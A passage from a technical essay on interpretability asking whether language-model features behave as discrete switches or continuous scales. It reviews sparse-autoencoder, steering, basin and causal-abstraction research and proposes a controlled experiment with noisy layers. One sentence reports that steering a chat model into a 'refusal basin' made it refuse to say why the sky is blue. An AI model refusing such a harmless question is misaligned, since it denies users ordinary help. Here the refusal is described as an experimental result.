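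The same doubt applies to the persistence that Peng and colleagues found. Texts may contain enough sparse structure for some features to reappear in every SAE, whatever the network has learned. Their comparison with principal components doesn't rule this out. Running the same three tests on an untrained embedding model would show how much of the effect comes from training.

### Rounding the strengths

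The most direct way to test whether features are switches is to remove the information in their strengths:

1. Replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and measure the prediction error.
2. Replace every nonzero strength with that feature's average nonzero strength, so that the feature is either on or off, and measure the error again.
3. Repeat with two, four and eight nonzero levels.
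4. As a control, keep each feature active on the same inputs but shuffle its strengths among them.

The rounded SAE has to be compared with the unrounded one, because SAEs already lose a lot of information before any rounding. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that when an SAE with 16 million entries replaced activations in GPT-4, the prediction error rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. If features are switches, rounding should add almost no error, and extra levels should hardly reduce it. If they are scales, each extra level should reduce the error by a predictable amount.

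A small reconstruction error doesn't show that features are switches, because on-off versions of completely graded features would still reproduce most of each activation. Suppose a feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whenever it is active. Replacing every active strength with the average of 0.5 gives a squared error equal to only a quarter of the feature's average squared strength. Using two levels instead of one reduces the error to about 6 per cent, and using four reduces it to less than 2 per cent. Whether the lost part mattered can only be determined by measuring the effect on the network's predictions.

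Few researchers seem to have published anything close to this test, and the nearest results are from 2025. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) forced the strengths to be 0 or 1 during training instead of rounding them afterwards. They used SmolLM2, a family of small language models, and mostly transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a block's output from its input. With the same number of active features, the on-off versions damaged the language model's predictions more than the continuous ones did, so the continuous strengths carried information that the model used.

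Quirke and colleagues suspect that some of that information reappeared elsewhere. In one layer, the on-off version had features that were active on more than half of all words and had no clear meaning, while no feature in the continuous version was active on more than 10 per cent. On average, on-off features were easier to interpret, but this advantage vanished when features were weighted by how often they were active. The on-off versions were good at identifying what a text was about. After some extra training, they beat the continuous versions at three of four layers on a test that detects concepts from a few features, scoring 67.8 against 60.4 at layer 9. Knowing which features are present may be enough to recognise a topic, even though predicting the next word also requires their strengths.

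*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a result more favourable to switches. Its on-off code reconstructed activations about as well as the methods it was compared with. But good reconstruction doesn't rule out graded features, because several on-off entries can together encode a strength, just as binary digits can encode a temperature. Quirke and colleagues mention that Ayonrinde and colleagues rounded the feature strengths of trained SAEs, but they rounded to 8 bits, which allows 256 levels and would barely change a continuous scale.

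Another experiment, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), did not use SAEs. It used language models in which most weights are zero, so that small groups of neurons and other components can perform a task. The researchers replaced the activation of each of these components with one of two values, depending on whether it was above or below a threshold. They introduced this change gradually during optimisation, then measured the error on the task. This often worked, so some parts of these models work as switches, or can after adjustment.

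The results were noisy, but on-off values generally worked better in models with more total parameters and the same number of nonzero ones. This counts against the argument from scarcity, which would predict more switches in models with less room. One possible reason is that a larger model can give each feature its own component, so a component's strength no longer has to represent several things at once. The tasks were also narrow, and many may have needed only a few distinct values.

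### Where the two accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the representations. Peng and colleagues reply to the evidence for curves using 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31". They took twelve month features from their largest Gemini SAE and plotted only the features' strengths, ignoring their directions. The strengths alone reproduced the curved arrangement of the dates, and eight colour features did the same for colours. Because they chose these features by inspection, the examples show that a few features can represent a curve but don't show how often this happens.

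If each date activated only its own month's feature, with equal strength, the twelve months would all be equally far apart and would not form a circle. The circle therefore depends on neighbouring months' features being active together, which is very close to what Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. For the calendar, both accounts describe twelve overlapping features whose joint activity gives a position on a curve, but they differ in whether they treat the features or the curve as basic.

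The atomic theory does have one real mathematical conflict with curved features, because a circle has no unique dictionary. Up, down, left and right are one dictionary for it, but the same four directions turned by 30 degrees work equally well, as do three directions 120 degrees apart. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, which excludes such cases because opposite directions cancel. But if a network really contains a circle, the atomic theory can't hold for that part of its activations, and an SAE's choice of directions there is partly arbitrary.

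The two accounts therefore make different predictions about separately trained SAEs. Atoms should reappear with the same directions, while the entries on a curve may differ from one SAE to another even though together they describe the same shape. Bhalla and colleagues found the second pattern when they compared SAEs of different designs on Llama. Individual directions matched poorly, but the positions that the SAEs gave to points on a particular curve agreed closely. Peng and colleagues found that a good share of directions matched, but they varied the size and data of one kind of SAE. The poorer match that Bhalla and colleagues found could therefore be due to the differences in design.

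The models also serve different purposes. An embedding model summarises a whole text so that software can compare it with others, and knowing the text's topics helps with that comparison. The middle layers of a chat model have to help predict the next word, which often depends on exact quantities. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their theory next on the residual stream of language models.

It's also quite possible that both accounts are right about different concepts in the same network. Temperatures and dates have a natural order, but "John Coltrane" and "hash browns", two of the features that Peng and colleagues found, do not. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) uses a tool that can represent either kind. Each of the tool's features multiplies two readings of the activation, so combinations of features can describe circles and other curved shapes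 by their equations. In the four examples shown, the first digits of years form a circle and the meanings of "new" form a triangle, while verb negation and conjunctions such as "although" look like ordinary directions.

A fairer comparison would use one language model and two sets of concepts, such as musicians and temperatures, chosen before looking at the activations. Researchers could train several SAEs of increasing size from different random starting points, then train the same series on a copy of the model with random weights. If the atomic theory holds throughout, the directions for both sets should stabilise as the SAEs grow. If only quantities lie on curves, the directions for musicians should stabilise while those for temperature keep splitting or differ between SAEs. Temperature would also give a stable direction if it were represented along a straight line, so the comparison should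 include weekdays or colours, which need more than one direction.

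## Whether a network treats nearby activations as the same

A curve or a cluster in activation space shows where activations lie, but not how later layers respond to the points in between. To test whether a network has categories in the functional sense, researchers have to alter activations and see how the output changes.

### Moving from one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, followed up an observation that Heimersheim and Mendel had made in GPT-2. Their method has four steps:

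1. Choose two prompts and record the activations A and B that they produce after the first layer, at the last token.
2. Run the model on the first prompt again, but replace A with A + α(B − A). At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the activation is B.
3. Take the last layer's activation, just before the model turns it into scores for the next word, and measure its distance d(α) from the one in the unaltered run.
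4. Repeat this for 50 evenly spaced values of α.

A plot of d(α)/d(1) is a straight line if the output changes at a constant rate along the path. If the path crosses a border, the plot is flat, then jumps, then is flat again. Janiak and colleagues call the areas between borders stable regions.

In Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, the researchers gradually moved the activations for "The house at the end of the street was very" toward those for the same sentence ending in "was in". The output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. When they moved from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" in a sentence about a dusty book, the plot of the output was close to a straight line. They conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions and similar ones usually share a region.

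They illustrate this contrast with only three pairs of each kind, though they report that a larger analysis supports it. Dividing by d(1) also hides the total change in the output. Two prompts in one stable region, where the output hardly changes, should produce a straight line, but so would two prompts on a long, smooth scale. The contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because more capable models make different predictions even for very similar prompts.

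To study the effects of size and training, Janiak and colleagues tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The jumps appeared during training and grew sharper, although they stopped sharpening earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. In two-dimensional slices through OLMo-7B's activation space, a smooth gradient of outputs turned into patches with clear borders, and a few patches seemed to split later in training. Other models, including GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama, behaved similarly, but Gemma didn't, and the paper doesn't explain why.

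Rescaling accounts for little of the jump, because the untrained models also rescale activations and their lines were nearly straight. Transformers rescale activations before using them, so their direction is mostly what matters. On a straight path between two equally long activations at right angles, the direction turns twice as fast in the middle as at the ends, which would produce a slight S-shape in any network.

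The borders also became sharper as models grew, which is the opposite of what the argument from scarcity implies. But size changes several things at once, including depth. OLMo-7B has twice as many layers as OLMo-1B, and each layer could sharpen the borders a little more. Depth probably isn't the only reason, because the two larger Qwen2 models both have 28 layers. Sharp borders also don't imply few categories, since a large model could have both sharper borders and many more regions. Janiak and colleagues didn't estimate the number of regions.

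They did show that the regions are much larger than the pieces into which individual neurons divide the space. On a path that appeared to cross a single border, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign, so the jump isn't just one neuron reaching its threshold.

### Basins between the middle layers

The distance d(α) has a weakness as a measure of change. If the output moves sideways, at a constant distance from where it started, the plot is flat although the output is still changing. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, avoid this by measuring speed. They also replace the straight path with a circle, so that the activation's length stays constant:

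γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ).

Here x is the starting activation, ‖x‖ is its length, x̂ is its direction, and u is a direction at right angles to x̂. The experiment passes points on this circle through a few layers and measures how fast the result moves as θ increases. Relative to the rest of the circle, the layers squeeze nearby activations together where the result moves slowly and spread them apart where it moves fast.

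In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, activations from real text sat in slow stretches, or basins, with the fastest points about 90 degrees away on either side. Artificial activations with the same average and overall pattern of variation also sat in basins. But on circles through two activations, real pairs usually had a fast stretch, or barrier, between them, while artificial pairs generally shared a single basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

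The barriers depend on the particular activations that text produces, which strengthens the evidence for regions. This dependence also fits the argument that layers might correct the errors caused by packing features together. Artificial activations tended to shrink in the first layers they passed through, while real ones grew. After more layers, the artificial ones grew at nearly the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues think the layers move artificial activations towards more natural parts of the space. They trace the effect mainly to the feed-forward layers, as do Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025).

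A basin is still not a category in the strict sense, because low speed means that the layers compress differences, which can still affect the output. Error correction could also act on a whole activation without setting each of its features fully on or fully off, as the packing argument suggests.

Finlayson and colleagues then tested whether the basins matter for behaviour. They found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, with English taking up the most space. Adding a fixed vector to a Llama activation in the middle of an English text often makes the model continue in Chinese. If this steering works by moving the activation from one basin to another, a fixed vector should sometimes fall short or overshoot. They therefore adjusted the vector's length for each activation so that the result landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin.

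On web text not used for tuning, this reduced the share of non-Chinese next tokens from 8.2 per cent, with the best fixed length, to 6.6 per cent. The share of Chinese tokens rose from 74.8 to 77.9 per cent (the rest, such as punctuation, belonged to neither language). The gain is modest, but the method set the length using only the speed, not the output, so the basins contain information about what the model will do. In another test, when they asked a chat model why the sky is blue and pushed the first token of its answer into a basin associated with refusals, the model refused to answer.

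### Why some paths are smooth

These jumps and barriers seem to conflict with the smooth steering that Bhalla and colleagues found for temperatures and weekdays. The experiments used different layers, paths and output measures, and each difference could contribute to the apparent conflict.

The choice of layer explains at most part of the difference between these results. Janiak and colleagues altered activations after the first layer, where the activations probably still reflect mostly the current token and nearly the whole network remains to sharpen any border. When they repeated the experiment after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still jumped. Finlayson and colleagues found barriers between real activations from layer 16 onwards in Llama, close to layer 19, where Bhalla and colleagues found smooth changes.

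The choice of path probably matters more. Bhalla and colleagues moved between neighbouring averages, such as one range of temperatures and the next, so they stayed close to activations that real sentences produce. A straight line between activations from unrelated prompts need not stay close to them. For example, if the circle of weekdays has radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, still near the circle, while the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. A jump on the longer path might show how the network handles a point that corresponds to no day. In the experiments with unrelated prompts, even the endpoint was artificial, because the model combined an activation from the second prompt with the earlier words of the first.

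On this reading the results are compatible, because prompts with neighbouring temperatures are similar, and Janiak and colleagues also found nearly straight lines for similar prompts. Finlayson and colleagues expect very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts, to lie along manifolds. Activations would then vary smoothly within regions, with barriers between regions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) similarly describes activations as forming many local regions, each with its own directions of variation. The regions it found in Llama-3.1-8B mostly grouped activations by meaning, while those in Gemma-2-2B mostly grouped them by type of token. This difference might be related to Gemma's missing plateaus, but the paper describes where activations lie, and the plateaus depend on how later layers respond to them.

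The final function that turns scores into probabilities can't be responsible for the jumps here, because Janiak and colleagues measured the output before that step, and Finlayson and colleagues found barriers between layers well before the end. Bhalla and colleagues measured the probabilities, where this function could have created jumps, but they changed smoothly.

The other possibility is that the need to predict separate words teaches the network to form regions. Qwen2-0.5B's top prediction was "quiet" after "the street was very" and "a" after "the street was in". An adjective and an article fit different sentence structures, so a mixture of those predictions is rarely useful, whereas a mixture of "chilly" and "warm" is often right because ordinary use draws no sharp line between them. If this explanation is correct, the task creates the borders, as it does in image classifiers, and no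 shortage of resources is needed.

### Replacing activations with codes

Looking for smooth paths and jumps tests the functional sense of "discrete". The descriptive sense requires that a finite set of codes can replace the activations. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman developed codebook features, which build such codes into a network. According to the Stanford AI Lab's summary of their work, each layer has a codebook, which is a large learned list of vectors. For every input, the layer finds the few vectors most similar to its activation and passes on only their sum. Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks after every attention head and every feed-forward block of a transformer, then trained the whole model.

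One test used a machine with 100 states, each of which leads to one of ten others with equal probability. The model received each state as two separate digits, so the sequence 42, 95, 12 became 4, 2, 9, 5, 1, 2, and it had to combine two digits to identify the current state. Almost every state received its own code in a feed-forward layer. When a code was active, the machine was in the matching state more than 97 per cent of the time, far more often than for any single neuron. Replacing one state's code with another's shifted the model's predictions towards the successors of the new state.

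The same method worked in language models with more than 400 million parameters. According to the summary, there was "little drop in accuracy", though it gives no figure, and the models still did well on standard tests of language modelling. Many codes had no obvious meaning, but some stood for months or for names beginning with B. Activating a code for football or dragons changed the topic of the generated text.

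But the number of possible codes may be enormous. If a layer summed eight vectors from a codebook of 10,000, it would have about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible outputs, which take 91 bits to tell apart. The residual stream adds up the outputs of many such codebooks. The machine with 100 states also couldn't test how codes would represent a continuous quantity such as temperature, because its correct answer was already a discrete list.

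Markovian Circuit Tracing looks for codes in a trained transformer without changing it. The project first appeared in May 2026, and Abdullah X has since replaced its design and main results. In the experiment described earlier, he grouped a small transformer's activations into four clusters and compared them with the four hidden states that generated its data. His three versions of the experiment differed in how clearly the visible symbols revealed the hidden state. An ideal observer who knew the process could name the current state 56 per cent of the time in the easy version, 52 per cent in the medium one and 38 per cent in the hard one.

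In one test, he checked whether the clusters followed the true rules for moving between states. The table shows the mismatch between those rules and the ones he recovered, so lower numbers are better.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained transformer, through an SAE | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
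| Shuffled states | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

The medium version gives the best evidence that training produced useful states. The trained transformer did clearly better than the untrained one, and interventions on activations had the expected effects. Replacing an activation with a real one from another sequence changed the output by 0.007 if both belonged to the same cluster and by 0.080 if they didn't. Moving an activation to the centre of the right cluster reduced the mismatch with the intended prediction from 0.385 to 0.188, while moving it to the centre of a wrong cluster gave a mismatch of 0.394.

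In the hard version, the clusters recovered the rules no better than shuffled labels did, and the centre of a wrong cluster worked almost as well as the centre of the right one. The process still had four discrete states, but the symbols revealed so little that a good predictor had to assign probabilities to several states, and four codes can't represent those probabilities. Abdullah X concludes that his results don't support literally discrete states inside the network.

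The SAE barely changed the result in the easy version and made it worse in the other two. It was small, with 128 entries, and trained for only two passes over the data, so this is weak evidence about larger SAEs. The clustering method was given the correct number of states (four) in advance, an advantage it wouldn't have in a real language model.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a whole calculation instead of a list of states. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if you can match each of its variables to part of the network's activations so that changing a variable and changing its match lead to the same results. The usual test is the interchange intervention, which copies part of an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

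Geiger and colleagues use a puzzle with four objects in two pairs. The answer is "yes" if both pairs contain matching objects or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A simple algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For example, if the input is two circles followed by a star and a moon, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no".

Now take another input whose first pair is a square and a triangle, which don't match. If you copy the algorithm's result for that pair into the original run, both pairs count as mismatched and the answer becomes "yes". If a network uses this algorithm, copying the corresponding part of its activation should also change its answer to "yes". Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

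The corresponding part is rarely a distinct set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues found the algorithm in a network trained on this puzzle only after rotating the activation space of a layer. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by adjusting the directions until swapping the values along them has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

A high score doesn't show that the network's version of the variable is discrete. Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built network in which one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so both are zero when the objects match. If the objects were digits, the pair 5 and 2 would give activations of 3 and 0, while 9 and 1 would give 8 and 0. The algorithm classifies both pairs as "different". The network could pass the test as long as its later layers gave the same answers for 3 and 8, even though the first neuron's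 activation depends on how far apart the digits are. Interchange interventions also don't show what happens between those values, because they use only activations that real inputs produce.

### When the match is too easy

A more serious objection is that researchers can choose how to match a network to an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, as they often do in networks without noise. A complicated enough map can then identify the exact input and look up the value that the algorithm would give to its variable, even if the network never computes that value.

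Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" with "Mary". With nonlinear maps, language models with random weights scored 100 per cent, so the score alone can't show that a network has learned the algorithm. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the map may therefore be informative, but they see no principled way to weigh it against accuracy.

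Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that allowing only linear maps, or only rotations, isn't a strong enough restriction. They imagine a language model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no connections to later layers. A separate direction in the model determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron with this direction, so that swapping "man" for "woman" appears to turn "is" into "are".

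For example, let g be the useless neuron, at −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and let n be the direction that controls the verb, which is negative for singular and positive for plural. Both sentences have singular subjects, so n is −1 in each. Suppose a researcher looks at g + n and g − n instead of g and n, which amounts to a rotation and a rescaling. In the sentence about a man, the sum is −4 and the difference is −2. In the sentence about a woman, the sum is 2. If the researcher copies only that sum into the sentence about a man, the difference stays at −2, so g becomes 0 and n becomes 2. This makes the verb plural, although the model never uses g.

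The paper found something similar in real models. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for doing so has a variable for carrying the one. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found directions that seemed to control this variable. Copying "no carry" into the sum of 27 and 64, for instance, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps like this often worked. But when the researchers removed those directions from the activations altogether, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent. This suggests that the model doesn't need those directions to add, though it isn't conclusive, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

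Intermediate scores are ambiguous. A score of 78 per cent, for example, could come from a noisy match on all inputs or an excellent match on only some. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate these cases by checking every pair of inputs. They look for a large group in which swapping activations in both directions gives the predicted results for at least 98 per cent of pairs, then ask what the inputs in that group have in common.

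They tried this on a version of GPT-2 trained to evaluate "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are simple true-or-false conditions. One part of an early activation matched the final answer with a score of about 78 per cent. The inputs it explained well were mostly those where "a and b" was false. In those cases the answer is c, so a part that tracks c looks as if it tracks the whole answer. This showed that the algorithm needed a separate variable for "a and b". After adding it, the researchers found a match for that variable too, and repeating the process revealed the value of a as another step. A network may therefore use a category for some inputs and not for others, and an average score hides this.

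In reply to the triviality proof, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is strange, since the map still lets a researcher control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to find the map. For example, if a network has a general variable for "these two match", directions found with shapes should also work for arrows pointing up and down. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps and found variables that helped predict a model's answers on altered versions of a task.

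*Parasite Features* moved activations to points all over the plane that its map had found and recorded the output at each one. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural sentences already lay in the areas that produced the matching verb. For carrying the one, the sums with and without a carry lay in an area where the output didn't change, and changing the answer meant moving at right angles to the direction from one group to the other. Because this sweep covers the points between real activations, it can also show whether the output changes gradually or at a border, which swapping alone can't.

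## An experiment that would test the causal claim

Suppose the heating network's narrow neuron takes just three values, for cold, mild and hot. The neuron may have been too noisy to carry more than three values. But the network may instead have learned from a building that was always near 5, 15 or 25 °C, or controlled a valve with only three positions. To find out whether a limit caused the categories, an experimenter has to change the limit and keep everything else the same.

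### Rival explanations

The data may already be clustered. Language models are trained on text about species, sports and countries, which naturally fall into distinct categories, so even a network with unlimited capacity might represent them that way.

The target may be categorical, as when a classifier picks a class or a language model predicts a token from a fixed list. *Regression as Classification* (2022) studies how a network's learned features depend on whether it outputs a number or a class. A categorical target can also combine with a limit such as noise, which can push a classifier's classes apart, as *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) suggests. Someone who added noise to a classifier and saw clusters could then wrongly attribute them to the noise alone.

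The training method may itself favour simple, discrete solutions. *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) analyses ReLU networks that start with small weights and learn in small steps. The neurons' weights tend to line up along a few directions, which depend on the data but not on the size of the network. The activations can still vary continuously, but the result shows that training can produce a small number of weight directions even when the network has room for more.

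Finally, the measuring method may impose the categories. For example, splitting a Gaussian variable into two groups at its mean accounts for 64 per cent of its variance, although the variable has no gaps. SAEs can mislead in a similar way. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the designs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth recovered them nearly perfectly in one version of the test.

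### The networks and their tasks

The experiment can use small networks like the heating network, with a hidden quantity that the experimenter controls. There are three versions of this quantity:

- a temperature spread evenly between −20 and 40 °C;
- a compass direction spread evenly round a circle;
- a temperature that falls into four clusters, centred on −15, 0, 20 and 35 °C, each with a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

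The network's input should be a list of 40 numbers, which a separate, fixed random network produces by mixing the quantity with an irrelevant one, such as humidity. If the network received the quantity directly, it could just copy the quantity. The irrelevant quantity also allows the transfer test, in which the experimenter trains a decoder on dry conditions and tests it on humid ones.

Each network has a few ordinary layers, then a narrow noisy layer, then a few more ordinary layers. The narrow layer's output must have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Otherwise, training could make the noise negligible by increasing the activations.

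For the categorical target, the network classifies the temperature as below 0 °C, between 0 and 20 °C, or above 20 °C. These borders cut two of the four clusters in half, so categories that come from the data will differ from those that come from the target. For compass directions, the classes are three equal arcs.

For the continuous target, the network outputs a probability density over all temperatures or directions, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the density at the true value. If the later layers make the best use of the noisy activation, the average loss equals a constant minus the mutual information between the quantity and that activation. Training therefore favors activations that carry as much information about the quantity as possible, which is the same optimization problem solved in the theory of noisy neurons.

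Squared error, the more obvious choice, favours a steep slope at the border instead of a clean break, which would make it harder to say whether the result counted as discrete. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the network sends 0 for temperatures below 10 °C and 1 for those above. At exactly 10 °C, sending 0 or 1 gives a typical error of 12.5 degrees, while sending 0.5 to the same later layers gives 10.3.

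The experimenter then varies one limit at a time from a common starting point. A reasonable plan has five noise levels, including zero, four widths for the noisy layer and three depths. That makes ten distinct settings, because the starting point counts only once. With three quantities and two targets, there are 60 combinations, and training each with ten random seeds gives 600 small networks. Varying training time needs no extra runs, because the experimenter can save each network at several points during training.

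In every cell, the experimenter measures the gaps between activations, the steepness of the output along a path, the loss after replacing activations with K codes, and the score on the transfer test. The gaps are easiest to see in the activation before the noise is added. The test temperatures should be evenly spaced, even for networks trained on clusters, so that any gaps come from the network.

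### The shape of the limit

In the theory of noisy neurons, the symmetry that matters is that of the space of possible activations, not that of the quantity being encoded. So to test whether a circle stays continuous, the experimenter has to encode compass direction in a circular layer, made of two neurons whose joint activation always has length 1 and equal noise in every direction. If compass direction were encoded in a single neuron with outputs from 0 to 1, the best code would have separate levels, because that range has ends.

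Swapping the layers provides another test. If an information limit makes representations discrete, a temperature sent through the circular layer should stay continuous, while a compass direction sent through the single neuron should break into levels. If clustered data are the cause, neither quantity should form categories in either layer, because both are evenly spread.

The shape of the limit also matters when the experimenter widens the layer. *The Capacity Achieving Distribution for the Amplitude Constrained Additive Gaussian Channel* (Dytso, Yagli and colleagues, 2019) studies noisy channels that limit the signal's total length. In more than one dimension, the best signals lie on a finite number of concentric shells, so a signal's length takes a few values while its direction varies continuously. If each neuron instead has its own range and its own noise, the best code uses separate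 levels in every neuron, and these combine into a grid. Eight neurons with two levels each have 256 combinations, enough to represent temperature in steps of about a quarter of a degree. The experimenter therefore has to count combinations as well as each neuron's levels.

A limit on average signal strength can favor continuous signals. *Generalization Bounds and Algorithms for Learning to Communicate over Additive Noise Channels* (2021) notes that with Gaussian noise and a limit on average power, the best signal is Gaussian and therefore continuous. *Phase Transitions of the Additive Uniform Noise Channel* (2025) reports that with uniform noise, penalizing stronger signals can switch the best code from separate points to a partly continuous one. A penalty on large activations could therefore change the prediction, so the main experiment should leave such penalties out.

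This is a problem for claims about transformers, which mostly use an activation's direction. If the noise were the same in every direction, limiting the information in a whole layer would not favor a few directions over a continuous range.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for noise levels of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, with a single neuron for temperatures and a circular layer for directions.

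| Cause of categories | Even temperatures, continuous target | Directions, continuous target | Clustered temperatures, continuous target | Even temperatures, three classes | Effect of less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information limit | 2, 3 and 5 levels | Continuous | 2, 3 and 5 levels | At most 3 levels | More levels |
| Clustered data | Continuous | Continuous | 4 categories | Continuous | None |
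| Categorical target | Continuous | Continuous | Continuous | 3 categories | None |
| Training method | Categories possible | Categories possible | Categories possible | Categories possible | None, but starting weights matter |
| Measuring method | Categories | Categories | Categories | Categories | None; surrogate data give them too |

The clustered temperatures best distinguish the explanations. At a noise level of 0.4, an information limit should merge the four clusters into two levels, with the border near 10 °C. At 0.1, it should produce five levels, one more than the number of clusters. If the data are the cause, the network should form four levels at both noise settings.

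Several causes could act together. For example, noise might produce categories only when the target is categorical. Noise would then have a strong effect in the three-class cells and none in the others. To detect this, the experiment needs both targets at every noise level.

### One cell in numbers

With evenly distributed temperatures, the continuous target and a noise of 0.4, the simplest code is an even scale, in which the activation rises steadily from 0 at −20 °C to 1 at 40 °C. This code carries about 0.30 bits. Alternatively, the neuron can send 0 for the colder half of the range and 1 for the warmer half. A threshold at 0.5 would misclassify about 11 per cent of these signals, but later layers can also use each signal's distance from the threshold, and the code then carries about 0.64 bits.

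| Noise | Best number of levels | Bits with an even scale | Bits with the best levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.54 | 1.76 |

Separate levels therefore help the neuron most when the noise is high. Compared with an even scale, they more than double the information it carries at a noise of 0.4, but add about 14 per cent at 0.1, so the experiment is most sensitive at high noise. The number of levels should keep growing as the noise falls, eventually as the 4/3 power of the range divided by the noise.

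If all ten networks at a noise of 0.4 keep a smooth scale and carry about 0.30 bits, the causal claim fails in the case most favourable to it. The experimenter can check whether a better code was available by starting another network with the two-level code. If this network keeps its two levels and has a loss 0.34 bits lower than the other ten, the limit favours categories but ordinary training doesn't find them, so premise 4 is false here.

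The claim would also fail if the neuron had two activation levels at all three noise settings, or with no noise, because something other than the limit would then be setting the number of levels. One possible cause is the sigmoid function, which flattens near 0 and 1 and can push activations to the ends of the range. Repeating the runs with a linear function clipped at 0 and 1 would test this.

The circular layer gives a less decisive result. Its best code is continuous, but a modest number of evenly spaced points can carry almost as much information when the noise is high. If categories appeared there, they would be evidence of a cause other than the limit, but they would barely raise the network's loss.

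### Cells that other work has partly filled

The closest match for the evenly spread quantity comes from Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*. They drew hidden quantities evenly from a fixed range and gave networks a series of noisy measurements of them, scrambled by a fixed random network. The networks were trained to give yes-or-no answers about whether the point defined by these quantities was on a particular side of randomly placed straight boundaries. In the recurrent networks they analysed, trained with two hidden quantities, the activations settled on a continuous surface that stored an estimate of both. These networks had therefore learned a scale from yes-or-no answers, much as Johnston and Fusi's networks did.

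Vafidis and colleagues prove that noise is needed to guarantee this result for an ideal predictor. Suppose the network has to estimate the probability that a room is warmer than 20 °C, and each reading has a typical error of one degree. The correct probability is about 69 per cent after a single reading of 20.5 °C and about 98 per cent after a single reading of 22 °C, so the reading's distance from the boundary can be calculated from the probability. With enough questions, the distances from their boundaries determine every hidden quantity. Without noise, the correct probability is 100 per cent for both readings, so the distance no longer affects the output.

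So noise can make a representation more continuous, which is the opposite of what the argument from scarcity predicts. But the result doesn't test an information limit, because this noise was in the input and the networks had no narrow noisy layer. It does mean the experimenter should vary the number of categorical questions and keep input noise separate from noise in the narrow layer.

*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) trained a varied set of recurrent networks to remember a circular quantity. Every network learned a solution with a continuous surface on which the activity changed only slowly. This fits the prediction for a circle with a continuous target, but the clustered-data and categorical-target explanations predict the same result, so this finding can't distinguish between the explanations.

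Two calculations about the brain support the prediction for an interval. *Neural Population Coding is Optimized by Discrete Tuning Curves* (2008) considers neurons that signal with electrical spikes and have a limit on their average number. The best response has three levels when the limit is 7 and four when it is 15, and it should become continuous as the limit grows indefinitely. *Efficient population coding of sensory stimuli* (Shao, Meister and Gjorgjieva, 2022) allows for other kinds of noise and responses of any shape, and also finds that the best responses are discrete unless the noise is negligible. Both papers calculate the best code but don't test whether training would find it, so the cell with even temperatures, a continuous target and a noisy bounded neuron still seems to be untested.

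### Controls

The experimenter should repeat every measurement on untrained networks with the same architecture, as Abdullah X did. Untrained networks would also show categories if the fixed random network that mixes the inputs had already created clusters.

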